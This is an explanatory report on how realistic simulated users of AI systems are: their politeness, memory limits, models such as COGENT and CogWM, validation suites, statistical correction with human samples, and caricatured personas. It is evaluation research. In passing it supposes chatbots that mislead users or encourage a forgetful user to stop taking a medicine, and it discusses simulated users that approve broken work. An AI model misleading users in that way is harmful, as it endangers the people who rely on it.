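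Unlike Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 was about as sensitive as people to whether the assistant disagreed, but it pushed back much more often overall. Showing Luna real users' reactions to similar replies didn't make it more sensitive. The results on correctness are exploratory and rely on language models' judgements. When Claude judged a sample of the challenges, real users also reacted noticeably to correctness, and the difference between them and Luna was smaller, though still large.

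### Politeness and complaints

Politeness is one of the clearest differences between people and simulators. In Wang, Geng and colleagues' study, 99.8 percent of simulated conversations were polite, compared with 4.7 percent of human ones, though people were mostly neutral rather than rude. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's suggestions in 95.6 percent of conversations, compared with 13.6 percent for people. Training language models to be courteous assistants would explain these differences, but forgetting or inattention hardly would.

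Even so, limits and habits aren't sharply distinct. Writing "Thank you for handling this for me!" takes effort, and a customer who avoids typing will leave it out. A penalty on words could therefore make a simulated user both briefer and less polite. To make some users chatty and others curt, the penalty would also have to vary realistically between users.

The evidence that simulators fail to complain is weaker than it appears. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent opens the wrong booking. The person repeats "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologises, asks for help and tells the agent to add three bags to a booking anyway. But the error-reaction score counts emotional and accusing words in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. On the 50 tasks in the smaller test, GPT-5-mini and people both used emotional words in 1.3 percent of messages.

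People may rarely complain to chatbots. In Wang, Geng and colleagues' study, only 3.3 percent of people's conversations contained any negative feedback. The bigger difference between real and simulated users was that 72 percent of people's conversations contained no feedback at all, while 99.6 percent of simulated conversations contained only praise. To resemble these people, a simulator would usually have to give no feedback.

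Simulators are not always too agreeable, either. Most of those Huang tested pushed back more than real users. *TRACER* (2026) compares how often simulated and real customers "convert", which in marketing means doing what a business wants, such as buying something. Real customers converted 51 percent of the time. General-purpose language models ranged from 6 to 80 percent, and models built for role-playing ranged from 10 to 26 percent.

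A missing memory limit can't easily explain why some simulators buy too readily and others hardly buy at all. Adding noise would pull all their purchase rates towards 50 percent, which is almost exactly the human rate, but it wouldn't help predict who buys. The general-purpose models predicted individual customers' decisions correctly only 50 to 59 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. To do better, a simulator needs a better account of what each customer wants.

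Prompts don't reliably produce the missing behaviour. In a prompt based on their own findings, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Share of messages, except where stated | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Unsure | 6% | 7% | 13% |
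| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |

The new prompt improved politeness and the pace of information, but it overdid the uncertainty and made emotional language rarer. Overall, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues tested only one prompt on one model, so they don't conclude that prompting can never work.

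### Giving a simulated user feelings

Another approach represents a user's wishes and feelings explicitly. In *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CogWM on about 150,000 user messages from conversations such as emotional support and requests for donations. Along with each message, CogWM generates the user's current beliefs, desires, intentions and emotion.

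The most important comparison is between CogWM and a version of the same model trained only to write the messages. CogWM predicted users' labelled emotions correctly 78 percent of the time, against 12 percent for the message-only model, but its wording was no closer to what people had written. It scored 0.417 on a measure of word overlap, and the message-only model scored 0.427. Both wrote messages of almost exactly human length, while prompted models wrote about twice as much. A language-model judge rated CogWM's messages much closer to people's. But it also rated the untrained model higher than the message-only model, even though the untrained model's messages were more than twice as long as people's and overlapped with them much less.

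Giving a simulated user explicit feelings makes it easier to inspect, but doesn't necessarily make it write more like a person. The feelings might change how it behaves over time, for instance if frustration builds up over several mistakes and finally makes the user leave. To show that, researchers need to compare the link between feelings and actions in simulated users with the same link in people.

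### COGENT

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer user by combining limits on memory and attention with changing states such as frustration. At each step, it takes a screenshot and masks the parts that the user would not notice. It can then recall stored facts or procedures, and it writes a short interpretation of the situation, which may be mistaken. Next, it judges whether the task is complete, updates the user's states, and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up. If it continues, it proposes several actions and picks one. A language model, GPT-5.4, carries out most of these steps, and a working memory of limited size connects them.

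In one demonstration, a report isn't available at first. With initial frustration set low, COGENT tries again and gets the report, but with it set high, COGENT stops after one attempt and asks for help. This shows that the frustration setting affects behaviour, but each demonstration is a single pair of runs chosen during development, with no comparison to people.

Chi and colleagues compared COGENT with people in three other tests. In the first, it received records of people working on 100 computer tasks and had to predict each of 1,208 actions. It predicted 59.8 percent of them exactly, compared with 53.7 percent for the same language model prompted to simulate a human user.

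In the second test, the simulators carried out 43 Windows tasks themselves. Chi and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn a simulator's sequence of actions into a person's, then divided by the sequence's length. The average was 0.511 for COGENT and 0.612 for the prompted simulator, compared with 0.344 between two people doing the same task. The measure is based only on the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, and excludes anything after the shorter sequence ends. People took about 30 actions on average and COGENT about 19, so the comparison leaves out much of what people did.

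COGENT also uses the language model several times per step. To control for this additional computation, Chi and colleagues tested a prompted simulator that proposes five actions and takes a majority vote. Its distance from people was 0.532, which wasn't significantly different from COGENT's. COGENT's overall mix of clicks, typing and other actions was still clearly closer to people's. The first test, which measured how well simulators predict actions, had no such control, so some of COGENT's lead there may come from additional computation.

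The third test concerned feelings. In an earlier study, 42 people had repeatedly reported their sleepiness, effort, frustration and four other states while using a computer. Chi and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of states was related, then did the same for one simulated person. The 21 relationships ranked similarly from weakest to strongest in both, with a correlation of 0.860 between the rankings. But their sizes differed by 0.397 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

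A language model might get the order right by using the meanings of the words. Someone who reads that a task was frustrating can guess that it also took effort. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that shared meanings may contribute to the result. Links between states and actions would be better evidence, but COGENT reproduced these less well. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated person tended to switch slightly more. People who reported more effort took more actions for each part of a task. COGENT showed the same tendency, but with only one simulated person and 55 tasks, this could have been chance.

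### Which parts of COGENT help?

Chi and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated the prediction test five times to find out what each part contributes. The unchanged version scored 57.3 percent in this experiment.

| Change to COGENT | Actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Reasons from the whole screen | 58.3% |
| Carries no memory from step to step | 56.9% |
| Forms no intermediate intentions | 58.7% |
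| Considers only actions suggested by visible controls | 53.1% |
| Doesn't assess whether its last action worked | 53.6% |

Only the last two changes made a statistically significant difference. Restricting the possible actions mostly made COGENT produce more invalid answers, and the loss of matches disappeared when Chi and colleagues excluded cases with processing errors. The loss from not assessing the last action remained, and nearly half of those lost matches concerned when people stopped.

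The clearest benefit therefore comes from an extra reasoning step rather than from a limit. COGENT predicts what people do better when it checks whether its last click worked. In this test, removing selective attention by giving it the whole screen, instead of only what the user would notice, made no detectable difference to accuracy. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.2.

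The results provide less evidence about memory and feelings. COGENT received up to two earlier screenshots and the actions that followed them, even without its own working memory. Its long-term memory store was empty in every version, and the simulated user had no frustration or other states to update. A longer task with these parts switched on could give a different result.

### Impatience, fatigue and inattention

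A simple model of impatience gives the user a fixed chance of quitting after each question. If that chance is 20 percent, a third of users would answer at least five questions, however good the questions were. Real patience seems to depend on the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users with a rule-of-thumb model of impatience, then tested it with people. Some of what the assistant learned carried over, but people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the impatience model wasn't designed to capture.

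The suggested explanation is that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Someone might leave satisfied after answering two good questions, but keep going through six poor ones because the assistant still hasn't asked about the one thing that matters. Resource rationality would predict this if answering takes effort and each answer has some value. A developer who treated every early exit as impatience would penalise the assistant that asked better questions.

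People also leave because they are annoyed. Huang found that real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, whereas GPT-6 Luna did the reverse. Simulators in general rarely declined to reply. Transcripts don't record why a person left, so annoyance is hard to distinguish from tiredness or from having got what they came for.

Researchers have tested fatigue even less. COGENT can select rest as an action, and sleepiness is one of the seven states in its third test, but Chi and colleagues didn't test whether sleepiness changes its actions the way it changes people's. A convincing test would have to compare people and simulators late in a long session, for example on whether they still check an agent's work.

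Attention has been tested far less than memory. Researchers have compared memory-limited models with thousands of pupils, question by question, but studies of conversation have mostly recorded what people wrote, not what they read. In Wang, Geng and colleagues' study, the assistants' replies to people averaged about 1,300 tokens. Someone who didn't act on a warning in such a reply may have skipped it, forgotten it or decided it didn't matter, and their next message often looks the same in all three cases.

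The best checks on inattention come from outside conversation. Eye-tracking in four-in-a-row confirmed that players often hadn't looked at the move they missed, and models of typing reproduce how people divide their gaze between the keyboard and the text. In web design, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares where people and language models first click when given a task. When a label clearly matched the task, the models tended to click where the designer intended. They rarely or never clicked some areas that many people took to be the answer. A newer reasoning model and much more detailed personas made almost no difference.

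Even the people who made these clicks may have seen the right label and expected something else to work, as an experienced user of similar sites might. A miss rate, which would hide the label from the simulated user at random, would reproduce oversights but not cases where many people choose the same wrong button because they share an expectation.

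## How can one test whether a simulated user is realistic enough for its purpose?

Any check of realism has to start from the decision that the simulated user will inform, because a simulated user can be realistic enough for one purpose and useless for another. A developer who wants to know which of two repair guides customers follow better needs a simulated customer who loses track where real customers do. It hardly matters if that customer says "thank you" too often. If the developer is testing how an agent handles rude customers, realistic manners matter more than realistic memory.

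Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and applies it to tests of language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates a loose idea, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. For example, "a forgetful customer" is a loose idea, and a precise version might be a customer who, five messages after reading a warning, acts on it as often as real customers do and forgets the same kinds of warning.

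Many tests of AI systems lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78 percent defined the concept they were meant to measure, 53 percent came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

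*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) turns the main kinds of evidence into questions for an evaluator. Does the test cover the whole concept, or only the part that is easy to measure? Does the score agree with an outside standard? Does it rise and fall with related measures but not with unrelated ones? For simulated users, the outside standard is what real people do with the same AI system.

### Five ways to match people

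| What matches | What this rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | A user who is far too capable or too weak overall | Mistakes in the wrong places, or two faults that cancel out |
| Effects of a changed condition | A fixed error rate that ignores the situation | The right reaction for the wrong reason |
| Mistakes on particular items | Forgetting or noise that strikes at random | One typical user copied many times |
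| Individual users | A crowd of identical average users | Copies that fail with a new kind of AI system |
| Verdicts on AI systems | Errors big enough to change the decision about the systems compared | A lucky match among a few systems |

The first two rows aren't enough on their own, since random forgetting passed both tests in Leong and colleagues' experiment.

A developer should also try changes that make no difference to people, because a simulated user that reacts to everything can pass a test that includes only changes known to matter. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison based on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the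 effects that had not been significant in people.

For individual users, the human ceiling is how well people match their own earlier responses. In a study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, researchers interviewed 1,000 people, built a simulated version of each, and compared its survey answers with the real person's. The simulated versions predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced them two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 percent of their answers, the simulation would predict 68 percent of them correctly. But these answers were mostly opinions. Memory and attention are harder to match person by person, because people's measured limits change so much between tasks.

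Small errors can still reverse a verdict if they differ between the AI systems being tested. Suppose real customers complete 60 percent of repairs with agent A, which writes long messages, and 70 percent with agent B, which writes short ones. A simulated customer with a perfect memory completes 75 percent with A and 72 percent with B. The simulation overestimates success by 15 points for A but only 2 for B, so A wrongly scores higher. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

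A simulated user may also match human results because the model memorised the experiments. Only one of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants tested the models' predictions on new scenarios, according to a review that Hullman and colleagues cite.

### Ten broken users

Researchers have built several suites of scores for simulated users, but a high score means little if a badly broken simulated user would also get one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the suites by breaking simulated users on purpose. They started from real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on products such as web apps, games and designs. A language model extracted a profile of each person, including their goal, requirements and style. A simulated user with this profile then repeated the session with a new agent, once normally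 and once with a fault added to the simulated user.

A suite caught a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell:

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its errors | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes |
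| States all requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Loses its list of requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debugs the agent's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faults caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none of the faults. It is a single number and is noisy in samples of 100 sessions. When the user's style changed, it fell in 91 percent of the samples, which wasn't reliable enough to count as catching the fault. None of the four suites detected favouritism, but the three in the table together detected every other fault, so a developer could learn a lot more by running all three than by running only one.

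Combined scores did worse. In SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, users who approved broken work got higher combined scores than normal ones, so a developer choosing by total score would have picked the faulty simulator. SWE-Together's score, for example, improves when users make fewer corrections and show less frustration, and the approving users made about seven fewer corrections per conversation.

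Reading the conversations isn't a reliable alternative. When people saw a normal and a broken version of the same session, they identified the broken one 56 percent of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. Even for users who approved broken work, the figure was only 66 percent.

### A suite with three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues responded to these gaps with a suite of their own, which scores a simulator on three levels:

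- Agent ranking: a judge model labels the user's reactions to each agent, such as accepting or correcting its work. The suite ranks the agents by how satisfied the simulated users were and compares this with a ranking based on real users' reactions.
- Population: the suite compares real and simulated users as groups, on their mix of actions, the length and style of their conversations, their reactions to errors, and how much of the information comes from them instead of the agent.
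- Individuals: judge models check whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and persona of the person it stands for.

The score for reactions to errors shows why such numbers need a human ceiling. It uses the difference Δ that an error makes to the chance of a negative reply:

Δ = P(negative reply after an error) − P(negative reply otherwise)

score = 100 × (1 − |Δ simulated − Δ real| / 2)

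Suppose real users reply negatively after 60 percent of errors and 30 percent of other messages, so the difference, Δ, is 0.3. A simulated user who ignores errors has a Δ of 0 but still scores 85 out of 100.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the suite to six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three of the simulators used their own profile method with different language models:

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individuals | Overall |
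|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile method, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on every level. The Sonnet 5 users resembled people more closely than SimulatorArena's did, both as a group and individually, but SimulatorArena's users ranked the agents more like real users did. The nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.44 imply that SimulatorArena put about 30 pairs in the same order as real users, and Sonnet 5 about 26. The difference of four pairs may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the most lifelike simulated users will rank agents most accurately.

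One pair of unmodified replays shows how a ranking can go wrong. A user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the images, and another supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The new suite caught all ten faults, but Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had chosen the faults themselves and designed the suite in response to what the others missed. Faults chosen by another team would be a fairer test. The new suite also has some of the weaknesses that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found elsewhere. Its population score rose by about 8 points when simulated users stopped too early. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so stopping early brought them closer to the human average. Individual broken conversations were also hard to tell from normal ones. With the cutoff set to accept 5 percent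 of the broken conversations, the best score accepted only 10 percent of the normal ones.

Whether a simulated user has made an error can also be debatable. In another session about a YouTube channel, the real user chose alternate history as the topic, and the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the goal, while the new suite reported a major change of goal. But the real user had started without a topic and picked one that the agent suggested, so it seems reasonable for the simulated user to choose differently with a different agent.

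The experiment's biggest gap for research on human limits is that the normal version counted as sound, although nothing limited its memory or attention. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any of these suites would detect a simulated user that remembers too much.

### The range of real users

A simulator could play everyone as a friendly, thorough person and still match many averages. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measure how well simulated users cover the variety of real ones. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, give background and respond to the assistant. A program then sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters and compares the share of real users (P) and simulated users (Q) in each:

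missed behaviour = Σ P × log(P / Q)

invented behaviour = Σ Q × log(Q / P)

Suppose there are only two clusters, curt and friendly, and 30 percent of real users are curt, compared with 3 percent of simulated ones. The sum for missed behaviour is 0.46 and the sum for invented behaviour is 0.25, so the simulator's main fault is producing too few curt users.

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations. One of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which rises both when a simulator misses behavior that real users show and when it invents behavior they don't. Between two groups of real users, the divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulators scored 0.246 and 0.411, and the one that did best at writing had trained on data that overlapped with the test. In coding, Gemini 3.1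 Pro tended to miss terse, businesslike users and to invent enthusiastic, grateful ones.

Many of the simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same model family, so repeating a test with several simulators may provide less independent evidence than it seems. Mixing simulators that behave differently can help a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding divergence to 0.226.

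The clusters seem meaningful, since people shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 87 percent of the time. However, the simulated users all talked to the same new assistant, while the real conversations came from an existing collection, so some of the measured gap may come from differences between the assistants. Comparing two groups of real users doesn't correct for this.

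### Correcting a simulator with a small human sample

A simulator that fails some of these checks can still be useful if the developer also tests real people. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = human average + λ × (average of the large simulated sample − average of the simulated versions of the same people)

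The number λ sets how much the simulator counts. At 0, the developer ignores it.

Suppose 100 real people talk to a support agent, and 47 reject its bad advice. The developer also simulates each of them, and 60 of the simulated versions reject the advice. In another 10,000 simulated conversations, 62 percent of the simulated users reject it. Simulated users clearly reject the advice too often, but the difference between 60 and 62 percent suggests that the 100 people were slightly less likely to reject it than users in general. The estimate adds this difference, multiplied by λ, to the real rate. It is 47 + (62 − 60) = 49 percent with λ = 1, and 48 percent with λ = 0.5.

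How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between what each person did and what their simulated version did. With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, n people give an estimate about as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without the simulator. The 100 people are equivalent to 110 if ρ is 0.3, and to 196 if it is 0.7. The simulator's 13-point error doesn't affect this precision, because the correction removes it. Adding random mistakes until the simulator also averages 47 percent would weaken the correlation and make the simulator less useful.

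So far, adding simulated responses to human ones has only slightly reduced the number of human responses needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. In two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent. People are hard to predict and don't always give the same answer twice.

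With very few people, the correction can be worse than using the human data alone, because the developer has to estimate the best λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate when this happens in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data and a very large simulated sample, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 people and 0.10 with 100. They also warn that using the same people both to choose λ and to calculate the result tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this, but requires a somewhat higher correlation.

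The method also assumes that the real and simulated users come from the same population, and that the simulator's training data excludes the people in the sample. Newer versions relax some of its other restrictions. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) allows for more complicated errors, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

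Rare failures remain a problem. If an agent seriously misleads one user in 1,000, a sample of 100 people has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. The developer then has almost no data for correcting the simulator on the outcome that matters most.

Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error still needs the simulator. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to judge this before running a large study. It defines a language model's equivalent sample size as the smallest amount of human data with which an ordinary statistical model would predict people's behavior as well as the language model does. If that size is 30 people, a developer who can recruit 200 may not gain much from the simulator.

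### A protocol for a user with limited memory

Suppose a company is choosing between a support agent that sends all nine steps of a repair at once and one that sends them one at a time. It plans to compare them using a simulated customer that keeps four short notes. It could test this customer as follows.

1. Before collecting any data, write down the number and length of the notes, the noise level, the language model and the result that would count as failure. The values should come from earlier research or from a separate group of customers, not from this test.

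2. Have real customers and simulated ones use both agents, with enough different repairs to show which steps people miss. Include a change that shouldn't matter to people, such as a new name for the agent.

3. Run the same language model in three other versions. One has only a persona prompt, another keeps four random notes, and the last has a full memory but makes enough random mistakes to match people's average.

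4. Report the human ceiling for averages, for the steps people miss and for which agent is better, by comparing random halves of the real customers.

5. Break the simulated customer on purpose, for example by giving it 40 notes, and check that the scores fall. If they don't, they can't detect the fault that the memory limit is supposed to fix.

6. Without changing any of the numbers, repeat the comparison on a different task, such as disputing a bill, and with an agent that played no part in the earlier steps.

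If the simulated customer matches people just as well with random notes as with chosen ones, the company has no evidence that the customer forgets what people forget. The notes add nothing for this purpose if random mistakes match people just as well. If the customer matches people on repairs but not on bills, its four notes describe the repair task better than they describe customers, and the company should use it only for repairs.

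## When do limited users become caricatures, and how does that distort an alignment evaluation?

A company that has checked its simulated forgetful customer against real ones still has to decide how many such customers to include in a test and how much they should differ. If every simulated customer can hold only four notes and never asks the agent to repeat anything, the test just repeats one caricature, even if the four-note limit comes from good research on memory.

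### Measuring a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature in a way that a program can measure. A caricature individuates, meaning that one can tell whom it depicts, and exaggerates that person's typical features. The study used GPT-4 to write forum posts and interview answers as 15 personas, such as a conservative, an 80-year-old or "a person".

Individuation is measured by how well a classifier can distinguish a persona's texts from those of the unspecified person on the same topic. If the classifier can't distinguish them, the persona isn't a caricature.

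To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues build a scale from the words that distinguish two kinds of text: what the persona writes when given no topic, and what the unspecified person writes about the topic. If *a* is a text's average similarity to the persona's end of the scale, then:

exaggeration = (a of the simulation − a of the unspecified person) / (a of the persona without a topic − a of the unspecified person)

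Suppose the three values are 0.2 for the simulation, −0.1 for the unspecified person and 0.3 for the persona without a topic. The exaggeration is (0.2 − (−0.1)) / (0.3 − (−0.1)) = 0.75, so the simulation is closer to the persona without a topic than to the unspecified person. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, and it wrote mainly about identity.

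In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so a tester may get a less exaggerated customer by asking for one with a lost parcel than by asking for one with an unspecified problem.

A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found little exaggeration by their measure when GPT-4 wrote as a woman, but one of the posts was still stereotypical, a happy review of a vacuum cleaner.

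The measure would probably catch a simulated customer who is prompted to be forgetful and apologises for a bad memory in every message. It could easily miss one whose forgetting comes from a program that deletes notes, because that customer might never mention memory. The text would then look ordinary even though every copy of the customer forgot in the same way. To detect this, a tester has to compare how much behaviour varies among simulated customers with how much it varies among real people.

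### Too alike, or too different?

Several later studies have compared the opinions and choices of simulated people with those of real people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their copies new questions. The copies' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

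The personal detail helped only a little. On an accuracy scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full copies scored 0.748, simulated people built from demographic facts alone scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The full copies were somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

The 500 questions included tests of cognitive ability, which gave the model evidence of what each person found hard. The copies still tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, so even a detailed description of someone's limits doesn't make a model act within them.

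Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much a person's group explains. Their measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10 percent of the variation among people and 60 to 69 percent among the models. More capable models did no better, and often exaggerated the link to politics more than the smallest model did.

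Other evidence suggests that models make groups too similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) selected pairs of groups that strongly disagree in real life and found that simulated members of the two groups often gave very similar answers.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the variance among real people is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so group membership explains 10 percent of the total. If both figures are 0.5 in a simulation, the simulated people differ less overall and the groups are closer together, but membership explains 50 percent of the variance.

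This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found that the models made gaps between groups two to four times too wide. A model that follows stereotypes could make both mistakes, widening the gaps people expect and missing unexpected ones.

Good overall averages can hide errors about particular groups. When Chen and colleagues asked models for a probability for each answer instead of a single answer, most of the models came close to the real distribution of opinions in the United States. But a company that used the simulated answers to find the group most attached to a view would have picked the wrong group in about half the American cases and most of the international ones.

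Flattening can also be worse for some groups than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), simulated Hispanic and Middle Eastern people described themselves with less variety than other groups and used more of the words that mark them as members of their group. Up to 10.5 percent of the texts by Hispanic personas weren't in English, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other racial group. But simulated Black people's opinions were the closest to those of their real counterparts, and simulated white people's were the furthest. A simulated group can therefore sound stereotyped while its opinions are fairly accurate.

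All these studies used prompts to create simulated people. A numerical limit on memory avoids the stereotypes in a prompt, but it can oversimplify people in other ways.

### How a memory limit flattens people

The simplest way is to give everyone the same value. Simulators use an average capacity of four, although Cowan's estimates ran from three to five. Suppose a third of customers can hold three steps of a repair, a third four and a third five. The table gives the share who can carry out a whole message:

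| Steps in the agent's message | Real customers | Simulated customers, all with four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% |

With four steps, the test detects no problem in an agent that loses a third of its customers, while with five steps it rates a bad agent as useless.

Giving every simulated user the average retention probability causes a similar error. Suppose half of real users retain a warning from one turn to the next with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, for an average of 0.8. After 20 turns, 18 percent of real users still remember the warning, but only 1 percent of simulated users do. Nearly all the real users who remember it are from the group with better memories, which the simulation leaves out.

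Giving each group its own limit can turn a small difference between averages into a rule that holds for every user. Suppose people under 55 can repeat 6.5 digits on average and older people 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2 digits in each group. If the groups are equally large, age explains about 15 percent of the variation, and in 28 percent of pairs made up of one older and one younger person, the older one remembers more. If a simulator gives everyone their group's average, age explains all of the variation, and no older user remembers more than a younger one. The same would happen with a single limit for all ten-year-olds.

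A simulated user with a realistic memory can still be a caricature if it lacks the habits people use to make up for forgetting. Real people write things down, scroll up to reread a message, or ask the agent to repeat it. In the earlier example, users who heard the warning about login codes reject the bad advice 47 percent of the time after five turns. If half of those who have forgotten the warning scroll up and find it, the figure rises to 68 percent.

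How often people reread depends on what they have forgotten. Someone halfway through a repair knows there is a next step and can look for it, but someone who has forgotten a warning may not know there was one. Giving a simulated user the same probability of rereading in both cases would create another caricature, one that is too careful about warnings or too helpless with repairs.

A test can also reveal different things about the agent when simulated users try to cope with their limits. When a customer asks "What was step four again?", the agent may repeat the step clearly or get it wrong. If simulated customers fail without asking, the developer learns how many steps they lost but not how the agent handles the question.

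### Stress tests and rates of harm

Whether an extreme simulated user is a fault depends on what the test is for. In a stress test, which looks for failures, if a chatbot encourages one forgetful user to stop taking a necessary medicine, the developer has something to fix, however rare such users are. But the simulated user must still be someone who could exist, because a failure that occurs only with a person who forgets each sentence before the next one begins may never harm anybody.

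An estimate of how often harm occurs needs the right mix of users. Suppose 5 percent of users are highly forgetful and a chatbot misleads 30 percent of them. It misleads 2 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

Testing only forgetful users would put the share of people misled at 30 percent, almost nine times the true rate, while leaving forgetful users out would put it at 2 percent and miss nearly half of the people misled.

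A random sample has the right mix on average, but it may contain very few of the users who matter most. In a random sample of 100 users, there is a 22 percent chance that the chatbot misleads no forgetful user. A better design tests 100 forgetful users and 100 others, then weights the two results by each group's share of the population. The same conversations can then serve as a stress test and as part of an estimate.

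The shares themselves can decide which system is better:

| | Forgetful users misled | Other users misled | Overall, if 5% are forgetful | Overall, if 10% are forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30% | 2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

B does better in a stress test. Overall, A misleads fewer users if 5 percent of them are forgetful, and B misleads fewer if 10 percent are, with a tie at about 9 percent. So a developer who knows everything about both chatbots but little about the users can't tell which one misleads fewer people. Even with exact figures, someone might prefer B because it spreads the harm more evenly, which is a judgement about fairness that simulation can't settle.

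The right share is hard to find partly because vulnerability changes from moment to moment. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, argues that most evaluations assume ideal users who weigh evidence carefully, and that real vulnerability depends on the person, the subject and the context. A normally attentive reader may miss a warning when in a hurry. The "5 percent" may therefore be better understood as a share of conversations than of people. Liu suggests testing systems on scenarios that vary time pressure, how a choice is framed and what the user already believes.

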